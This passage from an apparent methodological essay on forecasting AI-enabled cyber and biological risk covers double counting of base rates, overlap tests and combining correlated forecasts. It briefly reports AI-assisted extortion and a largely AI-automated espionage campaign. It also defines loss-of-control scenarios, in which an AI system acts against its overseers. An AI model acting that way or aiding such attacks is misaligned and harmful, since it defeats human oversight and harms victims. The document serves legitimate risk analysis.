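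*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes several precautions against double counting. The modellers leave out the step of evading detection, or set its probability to 100 percent, when other steps already account for detection. They sometimes treat preparation the same way, because an attacker who never gets ready makes no attempt, so the number of attempts already reflects failed preparation. They also ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

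These precautions make the product more accurate, but they also bring it closer to the historical record. If all four factors come from past data and no failure counts twice, the baseline should be close to the losses that actually occurred. An outside base rate for the same attacks would then add little information.

### Whether the baseline already includes AI

A baseline can also contain some of the uplift. Suppose an attack would cost $20 million a year without AI, and AI would multiply this by 2.25. If the team's data come from years when AI had already raised losses by 10 percent, its baseline will be $22 million. Multiplying that by 2.25 gives $49.5 million instead of $45 million, because it counts AI's early effect twice. If the experts instead estimate losses with AI directly and correctly say $45 million, the total is right but the implied uplift is too small, about 2.05 instead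 of 2.25. The team shows experts the baseline and asks for the new value, so either error could occur.

The team's baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and the team gives two reasons for thinking its data fit. First, most of its statistics cover roughly the previous two to three years, which it considers to be before attackers widely adopted AI. Second, the AI systems of the time did badly on the team's two benchmarks. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 percent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

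The dates suggest that the baseline may already include some AI-assisted attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites warnings from 2024 by the FBI and the European Union's cybersecurity agency about criminals using AI. It also describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. One of Murray and colleagues' baseline estimates relies partly on security alerts from the first quarter of 2025. A more heavily automated espionage campaign, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, came to light only in November 2025, too late to have much effect on the baseline.

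The benchmark scores are least convincing for phishing, the scenario with the largest uplift. The simulated experts attributed that uplift to AI's help with writing personalised emails and researching their recipients. Language models could write persuasive emails well before they could find flaws in software, and the team acknowledges that neither benchmark measures persuasive writing. The team's argument is stronger for more technical attacks. A few known cases don't establish that AI had changed overall losses by much, and defenders' use of AI may have lowered them.

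The problem will grow as people update the models. The team says its models need constant revision because cybercrime changes so fast, and newer loss figures will include more losses from attacks that used AI. Modelers who update the baseline with these figures but keep the old uplift will count much of AI's effect twice. They could avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed at an early date, or by estimating how much AI contributed to the newer losses and subtracting that amount.

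### What later losses would add

Comparing the baseline with recorded losses can expose a mistake, as long as the modellers did not use those losses to set the factors. If the factors multiply to $20 million and the records show $60 million, either the model or the records must be wrong. The comparison does not show which factor is at fault, and errors can cancel, for example if the model has too few attempts but too high a success rate. If the modellers adjust the factors until their product matches the $60 million, that figure has become an input and is no longer an independent check.

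Losses that occur after the model's publication are different, because nobody could have built them into it. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistently compiled yearly figures then show no effect, Murray and colleagues would take this as significant evidence against the model. A forecaster could then justifiably lower the estimate, even though the new figures might look just like the old base rate.

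Such evidence would still be hard to interpret. AI systems improve while attacks change, so a change in losses is difficult to link to a particular level of AI ability. The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, so flat losses could mean that AI was less useful to attackers than the experts thought, or that defenders improved just as quickly. Murray and colleagues therefore hope to register predictions in advance for controlled studies, which compare people working with and without AI.

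### A biological forecast with a stated baseline

Biological risk has a much thinner historical record. The book chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the origins of some major outbreaks as disputed. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have come from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Most experts in a 2024 survey thought COVID-19 probably had a natural origin, but about 20 percent thought another origin was more likely than not. The chapter adds that data on deliberate attacks are even scarcer.

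Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, therefore relied on judgement. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how this would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports these medians for the experts:

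| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The baseline of 0.3 percent a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years. If COVID-19 had a human cause, there has been at least one in the past fifty years, or at least 2 percent a year. Two forecasters with the same list of outbreaks could therefore start from very different historical rates, depending on how they judge the disputed origin of this one event.

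"Baseline" also means something different here from what it means in SaferAI's models. The experts gave 0.3 percent as their forecast for 2028 with no condition attached, so it includes whatever progress in AI they expected by then. Take an expert who gave exactly the median answers and saw a 10 percent chance that AI would match the virologists in time. Their risk if AI failed to do so must be

(0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9 = 0.17 percent.

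This expert's risk estimate is therefore nine times as high if AI matches the virologists as it is if AI falls short. Dividing 1.5 by the published baseline gives only five. Applying that fivefold increase to a historical rate from before modern AI would also be wrong, because the published baseline is a forecast that already includes some AI.

The forecasters considered thirteen scenarios about what AI could do and several combinations of safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute does not mention in its summary whether it gave them figures for past outbreaks, but they could have used such figures anyway. In an earlier tournament, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, most forecasters estimated the risk from natural pathogens by starting with the base rate and lowering it, usually because of advances in medicine and other technology. For engineered pathogens, they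 talked more about technology and the strategic value of such weapons.

The same people gave both the 1.5 percent estimate and the "base rate" of 0.3 percent, and the higher number was their answer if AI passed the test. Averaging the two because 1.5 percent seems alarming would therefore be a mistake. The institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the test by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. An expert who still stands by the conditional answer should now say 1.5 percent. They might reasonably revise it if the early result made them think the test was less relevant to real attacks, but that would be a judgement about the test, not about how rare epidemics are.

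Later evidence gives some grounds for such a revision. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with access to AI would complete all three. In the trial, 5 percent did, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The forecasters' median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They were right to update on the new evidence, but it concerned the uplift from mid-2025 models and should count for less with more capable ones.

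The forecasts also moved closer together in the second survey, as one would expect after everyone had seen the same trial and the same answers. The narrower range therefore does not amount to independent confirmation from each of the 65 respondents.

Agreement between studies can mislead in the same way. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a bottom-up model of epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He used case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and, where there was no precedent, rates from other fields. He estimated the risk at 0.15 percent a year, rising to 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent after reviewing his analysis. Righetti also co-authored the survey by Williams and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute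 helped with his own survey. The similar results are reassuring about consistency, but much weaker evidence than the same results would be from people who had never shared their work.

### Risks with no history

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Murray and colleagues note that this risk has no baseline in the usual sense, because it is zero without AI and multiplying zero by an uplift still gives zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* raises the same difficulty for attacks that nobody currently attempts. The modellers have to directly estimate the number of attempts with AI, rather than judge how much AI would increase an existing number.

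History can still affect the estimate through analogies. An expert judging whether a company would notice its AI system misbehaving might think of how long companies have taken to discover fraud, or of warnings that engineers ignored before industrial accidents. A reader who later lowers the model's result because complex technologies rarely cause catastrophes may be thinking of the same accidents. No data set would show this overlap. SaferAI asks its experts to write down the reasons for each estimate, and those notes may be the only record of the analogies.

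## Tests for whether a model already contains the base rate

An invented example shows how forecasters can check a model for overlap. A team wants the probability that a cyberattack will stop card payments across a country for more than a day next year. Incident reports from five similar countries over twenty years cover 100 country-years. Attackers made a serious attempt in 40 of them, gained control of a payment system in 10 and caused a long outage in 2, so the base rate is 2 percent. The team's model multiplies three probabilities:

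| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 40% | 60% |
| The attackers gain control | 25% | 50% |
| The outage lasts more than a day | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 5% | 15% |

A reader who thinks 15 percent is high may want to lower it because of the base rate. How much to lower it depends on s, the share of the base rate that the model already contains. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

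### Listing the evidence

The team first lists every data set, survey, expert and trend behind either forecast, and marks which forecast each was used in. Anything used in both is shared evidence.

| Evidence | Base rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Long outages (2 in 100 country-years) | Yes | |
| Serious attempts (40 in 100 country-years) | | Yes |
| Attempts that led to control (10 in 40) | | Yes |
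| Two payment engineers, on how long outages last | | Yes |
| Five security specialists, on the effects of AI | | Yes |

The first three rows are counts from the same incident reports, so the forecasts are not independent even though no row has two marks. The 40 attempts include the 10 that led to control, and those 10 include the 2 that caused long outages.

A dependency graph reveals indirect routes like this. The team draws an arrow from each source to everything people derived from it, then traces the arrows back from both forecasts to see whether they meet. Here they meet at the incident reports. There may also be a longer route. If the engineers helped investigate one of the two outages, that experience probably influenced their estimate of 50 percent.

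The list omits any source the builders have forgotten. It also doesn't measure how much a shared source matters, since a data set can appear in both columns and hardly affect the model.

### Switching off the AI effects

The team then runs the model with all AI effects set to zero. This takes minutes if the builders kept those effects separate. SaferAI's baseline is already such a run. A result close to the historical rate suggests that the model already contains the base rate.

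The payments model gives 5 percent without AI. That is −2.94 in log odds, and dividing it by the base rate's −3.89 gives an s of 0.76. The gap between the model and the base rate comes entirely from the last step, where the engineers put the chance that a break-in leads to a long outage at 50 percent. In the incident reports, 2 of 10 break-ins did, or 20 percent.

If the engineers didn't know about those ten break-ins, the model lacks that part of the history, and 0.76 is about right. But if they knew the figure and raised it on purpose, perhaps because banks have since moved their backup systems to the same cloud provider, the model contains the whole record plus a reason to depart from it, and s is 1.

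A match can also mislead, because a model can reach the base rate without using the incident reports. A team that had never seen them might arrive at 2 percent by testing the defences of payment systems. Its evidence would be separate, but multiplying its answer by the base-rate odds would still be wrong, because the model would already start from the right level. The incident reports would only make the team more confident of that level. The test doesn't work for loss of control, because there is no such risk without AI and the run would give zero either way.

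### Removing the history

The switch-off run leaves the historical inputs in place. To find out how much they matter, the team can replace each one with a *wide prior*, a distribution that treats a broad range of values as plausible. If the output changes a lot, the historical inputs had a large effect on it.

With AI still off, the team replaces the 40 and 25 percent with flat distributions from 0 to 100 percent, which each average 50 percent. The baseline rises from 5 to 12.5 percent, or by 1.00 in log odds. Dividing that by the base rate's 3.89 seems to put s at only 0.26.

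The wide priors cause the low figure. Any three-step model with no information about its steps gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, which in log odds is halfway from 50 percent to the base rate. A five-step model would give 3 percent.

Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, describes the same problem in engineering. Suppose a system fails if either of its two components fails, and in ten tests it fails once, because of the first component. An analyst who starts with a flat prior for each component gets an average system failure probability of about 24 percent, while one who starts with a flat prior for the whole system gets about 17 percent. The results differ because flat priors on the components imply a 75 percent chance of system failure before any test, while a flat prior on the system implies 50 percent. Guarro says that an assessor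 cannot claim complete ignorance about the components and the system at the same time.

If the payments team accepted an s of 0.26 and added the "missing" 74 percent of the base rate, its forecast without AI would fall to 0.29 percent, a seventh of the historical rate, though nobody has evidence that payments have become safer. The effect of having three steps therefore has to count toward s, which brings s back to 0.76.

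Removal works better for finding out which inputs matter, though it can mislead there too. Widening the figure for attempts alone raises the baseline only from 5 to 6.25 percent because that figure, which came entirely from the incident reports, happened to be close to 50 percent already.

Together, the three tests put s between 0.76 and 1. If s is 1, the forecast with AI stays at 15 percent. If it is 0.76, adding the missing part of the base rate lowers the forecast to 6.4 percent. The team could get almost the same answer, 6 percent, by replacing the engineers' 50 percent with the 20 percent from the incident reports. Applying the whole base rate again would give 0.36 percent, far below the 6.4 to 15 percent range.

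### When two sets of data record the same failures

Reliability engineers often have data on both a whole system and its parts. *Reliability analysis of a complex system with hybrid structures* (2021) explains that testing a whole system repeatedly can be too expensive, so engineers fit sensors to subsystems and components and collect all the data in one experiment. Jackson and Mosleh (2016), in *Bayesian inference with overlapping data*, call data sets *overlapping* if they come from the same process at the same time. They warn that analysts who treat such data as separate can lose information and draw wrong conclusions.

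Treating overlapping data as separate loses information that is easy to miss. Suppose a plant needs only one of its two pumps, and a sensor shows that pump A has failed while the plant keeps running. As separate data, these readings are one failure of pump A and one success for the plant. An engineer who knows that both come from the same moment can also conclude that pump B was working. Jackson (2011), in a thesis also called *Bayesian Inference with Overlapping Data*, makes the general point that when a system works despite a failed part, that is evidence about the other parts.

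The payments team similarly lost information by relying on the engineers' judgement for the third step. Eight of the ten break-ins did not cause a long outage, and the outage data would be more useful for estimating that step than for adjusting the final 15 percent.

If component data and system data come from separate tests, both can count in full. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) gives an example with three components and ten tests of the full system, run independently of the component tests. Combining the component and system results gave a less uncertain estimate for the system than for any single component.

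Aggregate and component data on the same events seldom lead to exactly the same answer. Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, imagines a consulting firm where four experts examine each client's request in turn and any of them can reject it. The firm accepts two requests out of six. An analyst who knows only this total estimates the probability of acceptance at 22.4 percent. An analyst who also knows which expert rejected each of the other four requests estimates it at between 19.1 and 26.7 percent, depending on which experts rejected them.

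Azaiez gives the exact condition for the two analyses to agree whatever the data. Each expert's prior is equivalent to a number of imaginary past acceptances and rejections, and their total must equal the previous expert's imaginary acceptances. The payments data follow the same pattern, with 40 attempts in 100 country-years, 10 break-ins in those 40 attempts, and 2 long outages in those 10 break-ins. A model that estimated all three probabilities from these data would return exactly 2 percent, so an exact match with the base rate in a switch-off run is a strong sign that both came from the same data.

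Azaiez and Vicki Bier had earlier worked out such results for engineering systems. Their paper *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes disagreement between the two levels as "almost inevitable". Johnson (2010) argues in *Bayesian aggregation error?* that Bayesian methods would be faulty only if the answers agreed, although some people saw the disagreement as a flaw. Johnson's argument seems right, because a total doesn't show which part failed. A small gap between a model's baseline and the base rate is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks some of the history.

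### Running the model from an earlier date

A *hindcast* runs the model on information from an earlier date. It takes more work than the tests above because the team has to reconstruct what each source contained at the time.

Suppose that five years ago the payments data covered 75 country-years, with 30 attempts, 5 break-ins and 1 long outage. The base rate would have been 1.3 percent, and the model, with those inputs and no AI, would have given 3.3 percent. Both figures are a third lower than today's, which suggests that both depend on the same history. However, if attacks really became more successful over those five years, the estimate from a good model built on separate evidence would also have risen.

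Later knowledge can also leak into a hindcast, for example through official statistics, which are often revised after their first release. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compared a recession model with a survey of professional forecasters, and gave the model only the version of the data that the forecasters had at the time. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, turned each economic indicator into a yes-or-no warning sign. To keep later data from influencing the threshold for a warning, they set it using data from 1960 to 1989 and kept it fixed for all their forecasts from 1990 on.

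Such precautions work for data but not for people, since the payment engineers can't give the opinion they would have held before the second outage. A language model used as an expert has the same problem if its training data include later events. A hindcast also reveals little about the AI effects, because the further back it goes, the less AI there was to help attackers.

### Comparing both forecasts with what happened

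Economists have a more direct test. One forecast *encompasses* another if it contains all the useful information in it, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) explains. To test this, the forecaster collects many past questions with known answers and fits a regression:

outcome = α + β₁ × model's forecast + β₂ × base-rate forecast + error.

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If β₂ is close to zero, the base rate adds nothing to the model. The base rate has to vary between questions, for example from country to country. If it is always 2 percent, the regression cannot separate its effect from the constant α.

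Yock Chong and David Hendry proposed such tests in 1986 to check large economic models. Their version fixes β₁ at 1, so it tests whether the second forecast can predict the first one's errors. Clements and Harvey recommend estimating both weights freely, because the restricted versions can fail when forecasters don't make the best use of their information. In one simulation where the first forecast did encompass the second, a version that forces the weights to sum to one wrongly concluded otherwise in 33 percent of samples of 500 forecasts, instead of the intended 5 percent.

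Billakanti and Shin used the log odds of both forecasts in their regression instead of the probabilities. This suits the question of double counting. In a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of the outcome, Chong and Hendry's restriction gives

log odds = α + m + β₂b,

where m and b are the log odds of the model's forecast and of the base rate. If α is zero, this is the earlier rule for adding the missing part of a base rate, with β₂ equal to 1 − s. A negative β₂ would then suggest that the builders had counted the base rate more than once. Researchers usually test only for positive weights, so anyone looking for double counting should test for both.

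A β₂ of zero could mean that the model contains the base rate, or that the reference class is too poor for its base rate to be useful. A negative weight can also have another cause. In one of Clements and Harvey's examples, the first forecast left out a factor related to the variable it used, and the second forecast got a weight of −0.66 even though it was based on a variable with no effect of its own on the outcome.

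If the base-rate forecast is the model with its AI effects switched off, it is a special case of the full model's forecast, and the usual calculations of statistical significance don't apply. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) deals with such cases.

The main obstacle is the amount of data required. Clements and Harvey simulated an event that happened about half the time and two forecasts of it that contained equally valuable information. Their recommended test detected the second forecast's contribution in 25 percent of samples of 25 forecasts, 63 percent of samples of 100 and 88 percent of samples of 200. If the events each had a 2 percent probability, 200 questions would include only about four occurrences.

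Recession forecasters face a milder form of the problem. Billakanti and Shin had 420 months of outcomes, but only 36 were recession months, from four recessions. They still got a clear result for forecasts three months ahead, with a weight of 0.63 on their own model and 0.003 on a standard one. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, every outcome is zero and the regression cannot estimate any weights. Forecasters could run it on ordinary cyberattacks instead, but the result would apply to the rare events only if the model's builders had used history in the same way for both.

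### Asking experts before and after they see the base rate

With two outages in its data, the payments team can't run a useful regression, but it can show its engineers that 2 of 10 break-ins led to a long outage and ask for their estimate again. If they lower it from 50 percent to 20, the model lacked that history and s was 0.76. If they keep it at 50 percent and explain what has changed since, s is 1.

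It is better to plan a before-and-after test before building the model. Experts give an estimate, see the base rate and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues show their experts the base rates first, which probably improves the estimates but leaves no earlier figures for comparison. They could instead show the base rates after the first of their two rounds. They would then need to collect another estimate before the experts' discussion, to separate the effect of the base rates from that of the other experts' arguments.

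If an expert changes their estimate after seeing the base rate, the base rate may have been new to them, or they may have anchored on the number. Giving a comparison group an irrelevant number would show how large the anchoring effect is. If the estimate doesn't change, the expert may have already known the base rate or may be ignoring it. Asking experts to guess the historical rate before they see it helps distinguish these two explanations.

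### History that leaves no trace

An engineer who has never read an incident report may still have absorbed the history over twenty years in which payment systems rarely failed. The engineer would have no source to list, so the overlap wouldn't appear in the evidence table, and the team wouldn't know to remove that estimate along with the historical inputs. The switch-off run would measure the level of the baseline but not where it came from. After seeing the base rate, the engineer might leave the estimate unchanged, as would someone who ignores base rates.

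History can also influence the estimates of the AI effects. The security specialists may have kept their estimates low because long outages are rare, or the team may have thrown out an earlier version of the model because it gave 40 percent. Neither influence would show up when the AI effects are off, and it could be reconstructed later only if someone kept the drafts. So s could exceed 1. If the builders had in effect counted the base rate 1.1 times, the right forecast would be 21 percent instead of 15.

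## Combining forecasts that share information

Forecasts can share more than a base rate. If two teams read the same survey, hired the same specialists or extrapolated the same trend, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. The simplest way to account for this is to use the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one team's error doesn't help predict the other's and 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion.

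### Weights for two correlated estimates

Suppose team A estimates that a certain kind of cyberattack will cost $40 million next year, and team B estimates $60 million. Neither team leans high or low in general, but A is more accurate. The standard deviation of its error, which is roughly the error's typical size, is $10 million, and B's is $20 million. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, derived the weights that give the combined estimate the smallest variance (the square of the standard deviation). With ρ for the correlation, the weight on A is

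w = (σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

and B gets the remaining 1 − w.

| Correlation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $44.0m | $8.9m |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | $42.5m | $9.7m |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | $40.0m | $10.0m |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | $33.3m | $8.9m |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | $28.6m | $7.4m |

At a correlation of 0.5, B's estimate adds nothing to A's, just as it would if B had copied A's figure and added unrelated errors. Similarly, a base rate adds nothing to a sound model that already contains it.

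When the correlation exceeds 0.5, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, the weight on B becomes negative and the combined estimate falls below both teams' figures. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why this makes sense. The teams tend to err in the same direction, and B tends to err by more, so if B's figure is higher than A's, both are probably too high. With a correlation of 1, B's error would always be twice A's, so the true loss would have to be $20 million, with A $20 million too high and B $40 million too high.

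Few people know the correlation and the standard deviations well enough to rely on this. If the correlation is 0.95 and the standard deviations are 10 and 11, the more accurate team should get a weight of 1.375, but an analyst who is mistaken about which team is more accurate would give it −0.375. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, as Radchenko and colleagues note. In a test on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they did better by using years of past forecasts to tune how negative the weights could be, and beat equal weights by more than 10 percent for inflation. A forecaster who is only guessing at the correlation should probably set negative weights to zero.

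### How many independent sources a group is worth

Now suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. If each has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

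This formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent ones, so the second and third together add only about 15 percent of what one independent forecaster would. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here, so even a survey of a thousand such forecasters would be equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent ones.

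Correlations this high are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports. Using 0.60 in the formula for m makes thirteen forecasters equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. However, the formula requires the correlation between errors, which may be lower than the correlation between forecasts because forecasts can also agree by being right.

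An outsider can therefore be more useful than another leading expert. Broomell and Budescu cite a result by Robin Hogarth that it is better to add experts who lower the group's average correlation than to add the most accurate ones. Team A alone has a standard deviation of $10 million. Adding an equally accurate team with a correlation of 0.8 reduces this to $9.5 million, while adding a less accurate but independent team, with a standard deviation of $13 million, reduces it to $7.9 million.

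The effective number also applies to probabilities. Suppose three specialists start from a base rate of 1 percent and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, so that all three say 9.2 percent. Let b be the log odds of the base rate and mᵢ the log odds of each specialist's forecast. If their evidence is equally strong and normally distributed given the outcome, the right answer is

log odds = b + Σ(mᵢ − b) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

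where ρ is now the correlation between their evidence given the outcome. The base rate counts once and the evidence counts m times.

| Correlation | Effective number of sources | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.2% |

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn 2012) derives a more general weighted pool of log odds for cases with few past data. It includes a prior for the event, each expert's accuracy and bias, and a measure of dependence between experts. These additions don't remove the sensitivity to dependence shown in the table. An earlier paper on the normal case, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, also found that the answer depends heavily on the degree of dependence.

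### Forecasts as partial information

So far, we have assumed that forecasters differ because each makes random mistakes. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, propose that they differ mainly because they use different information. In their *partial information framework*, every forecaster is calibrated, so when a forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, 30 percent of them happen. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A calibrated forecast is then a conditional expectation, the expected value of Y given the information the forecaster used. This excludes information the forecaster had but ignored.

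If forecasters are calibrated, a larger variance in their answers across many questions of the same kind means they have more information, whereas in the previous approach it meant larger mistakes. A forecaster with no specific information gives the base rate every time, so the variance is zero, while one with complete information always says 0 or 100 percent, which gives the largest possible variance.

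*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the covariance between two forecasters' answers, which measures how far they depart from the base rate together, can indicate how much information they share. If forecaster B knows everything that forecaster A knows, the covariance equals the variance of A's forecasts. The outcome can be treated as the forecast of someone who knows everything, so its covariance with any forecast equals that forecast's variance. We can therefore work out how the outcome depends on the forecasts without having seen any outcomes.

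The result is the *revealed aggregator*, the expected outcome given all the forecasts. For quantities with a normal distribution it is

μ + dᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ),

where X is the list of forecasts, μ is the prior mean, Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and d is the list of variances alone. Probabilities require a similar formula on a transformed scale.

If two forecasters have equal amounts of information and share a fraction λ of it, each forecast's distance from μ gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The weights sum to 1 if the forecasters share all their information and to 2 if they share none. For n forecasters, the weights sum to n/(1 + (n − 1)λ). This is the formula for the effective number of sources, with λ in place of the correlation between errors.

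The forecasts from a single question are not enough to determine λ. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the probability that the coin has two heads at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3, their average is also 2/3. That is the right combined answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips of the same coin, the right answer is 4/5.

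Even knowing that two forecasters have nothing in common may not be enough. In an invented version of their second example, half of all hacking groups have an insider at the target, half have stolen passwords, and the two are unrelated. One forecaster learns that a certain group has an insider, and the other learns that it has passwords. Each gives the attack a 60 percent chance. The right combined answer depends on how the two facts work together:

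| The group has | Chance if either one is enough | Chance if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| An insider and passwords | 60% | 90% |
| Only one of them | 60% | 30% |
| Neither | 0% | 30% |

In both cases, a forecaster who knows only whether the group has an insider should say 60 percent if it does and 30 percent if it doesn't. The same is true for a forecaster who knows only whether the group has the passwords. The forecasters' entire records could therefore be identical in the two cases, even though the right forecast for a group with both an insider and the passwords is 60 percent in one case and 90 percent in the other.

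*Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) cites a proof that no method can reliably combine a single set of forecasts from many experts without information about how the experts' knowledge is related. A forecaster therefore has to get that information from a source other than those forecasts.

### What an average does to shared and private evidence

People often say that an average counts shared information too many times. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, shows that this is not quite right. Suppose attacks of some kind usually cost $100 million a year, and two teams estimate next year's cost at $116 million and $112 million. Each team started from 100 and added the effect of a report that both had read, then the effect of its own interviews. These three effects are independent, and the best estimate adds all of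 them to 100. Here are three ways the teams could have reached the same figures:

| Shared report | Team A's interviews | Team B's interviews | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | +2 | −2 | $114m |
| +10 | +6 | +2 | $118m |
| +2 | +14 | +10 | $126m |

The average is $114 million in every row. Writing S for the shared effect and P_A and P_B for the private ones, a weighted average adds

w(S + P_A) + (1 − w)(S + P_B) = S + wP_A + (1 − w)P_B.

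As with geometric pooling, the shared report counts once and each team's interviews count too little. Larger weights would count the interviews more fully but would also count the report more than once, because a weight on a team's estimate applies to everything in it. If the report and each set of interviews typically have effects of the same size, the best fixed weights are 2/3 on each team's distance from 100. These weights count the report 4/3 times and each set of interviews 2/3 times, and they give $118.7 million in all three rows. The overcounting is deliberate, because counting the interviews more fully reduces the expected error by more than overcounting the report increases it.

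Better weights can't solve this problem, but the teams could solve it by publishing their +10 for the report separately from their figures for the interviews. Anyone could then count the +10 once and add both interview figures. Forecasters can do the same with probabilities by publishing a base rate and a separate likelihood ratio for each main piece of evidence.

### When extremizing helps and when it harms

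Extremizing is meant to restore the private evidence that averaging weakens. How far to push the average depends on how much of the evidence is private. In 1906, 787 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average of 1,197 pounds was one pound off. Satopää points out that they were all looking at the same ox. Averaging cancelled their random errors, and there was little private information to restore.

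Forecasters of geopolitical questions may draw on different information, with one following the Russian press and another the bond market. In the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers, moving the average forecast further from 50 percent made it more accurate. Teams of superforecasters needed little or no adjustment. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to team members being well informed and sharing what they knew, so that each forecast already contained most of the group's information.

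One method for combining forecasts uses only the forecasts for a single event. It estimates how much information the forecasters share from how closely their forecasts agree, and how much information they have from how far the forecasts are from 50 percent. In its developers' own test, on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, its mean Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the linear average and 0.128 for the average of log odds (lower is better). The improvement is modest, and the events were not especially rare, since 23 of the 123 happened.

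The method would be risky for catastrophes because it assumes a prior of 50 percent. If ten people know only that an event has a base rate of 1 percent, their forecasts are so far from 50 percent that the method would treat them as very well informed. The more general framework of Satopää, Jensen and colleagues allows other priors. Like Lichtendahl and colleagues, Satopää and Ungar measure extremizing relative to the base rate in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015).

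Extremizing does harm when the evidence is shared, even if it starts from the right point. The three specialists each said 9.2 percent, and giving their evidence a total weight of two would raise the forecast to 50 percent. That is correct if the correlation between their evidence is 0.25, but if all three relied on the same report, the forecast should stay at 9.2 percent. Specialists in AI risk share so many sources that the correlation is probably well above 0.25.

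Satopää and colleagues prove that a small push toward the extremes is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it, unless all forecasters have equal amounts of information. The proof assumes a 50 percent prior and calibrated forecasters. If specialists tend to exaggerate the effects of AI, extremizing their average makes the exaggeration worse.

### Combining estimates with an unknown correlation

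Engineers who build tracking and navigation systems often don't know how their estimates are correlated. Sensors in a network pass estimates to each other, and one may receive its own data back in a neighbour's report. In the 1990s Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed *covariance intersection* for this situation. It chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and combines the two estimates x_A and x_B as follows:

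1/σ² = ω/σ_A² + (1 − ω)/σ_B²

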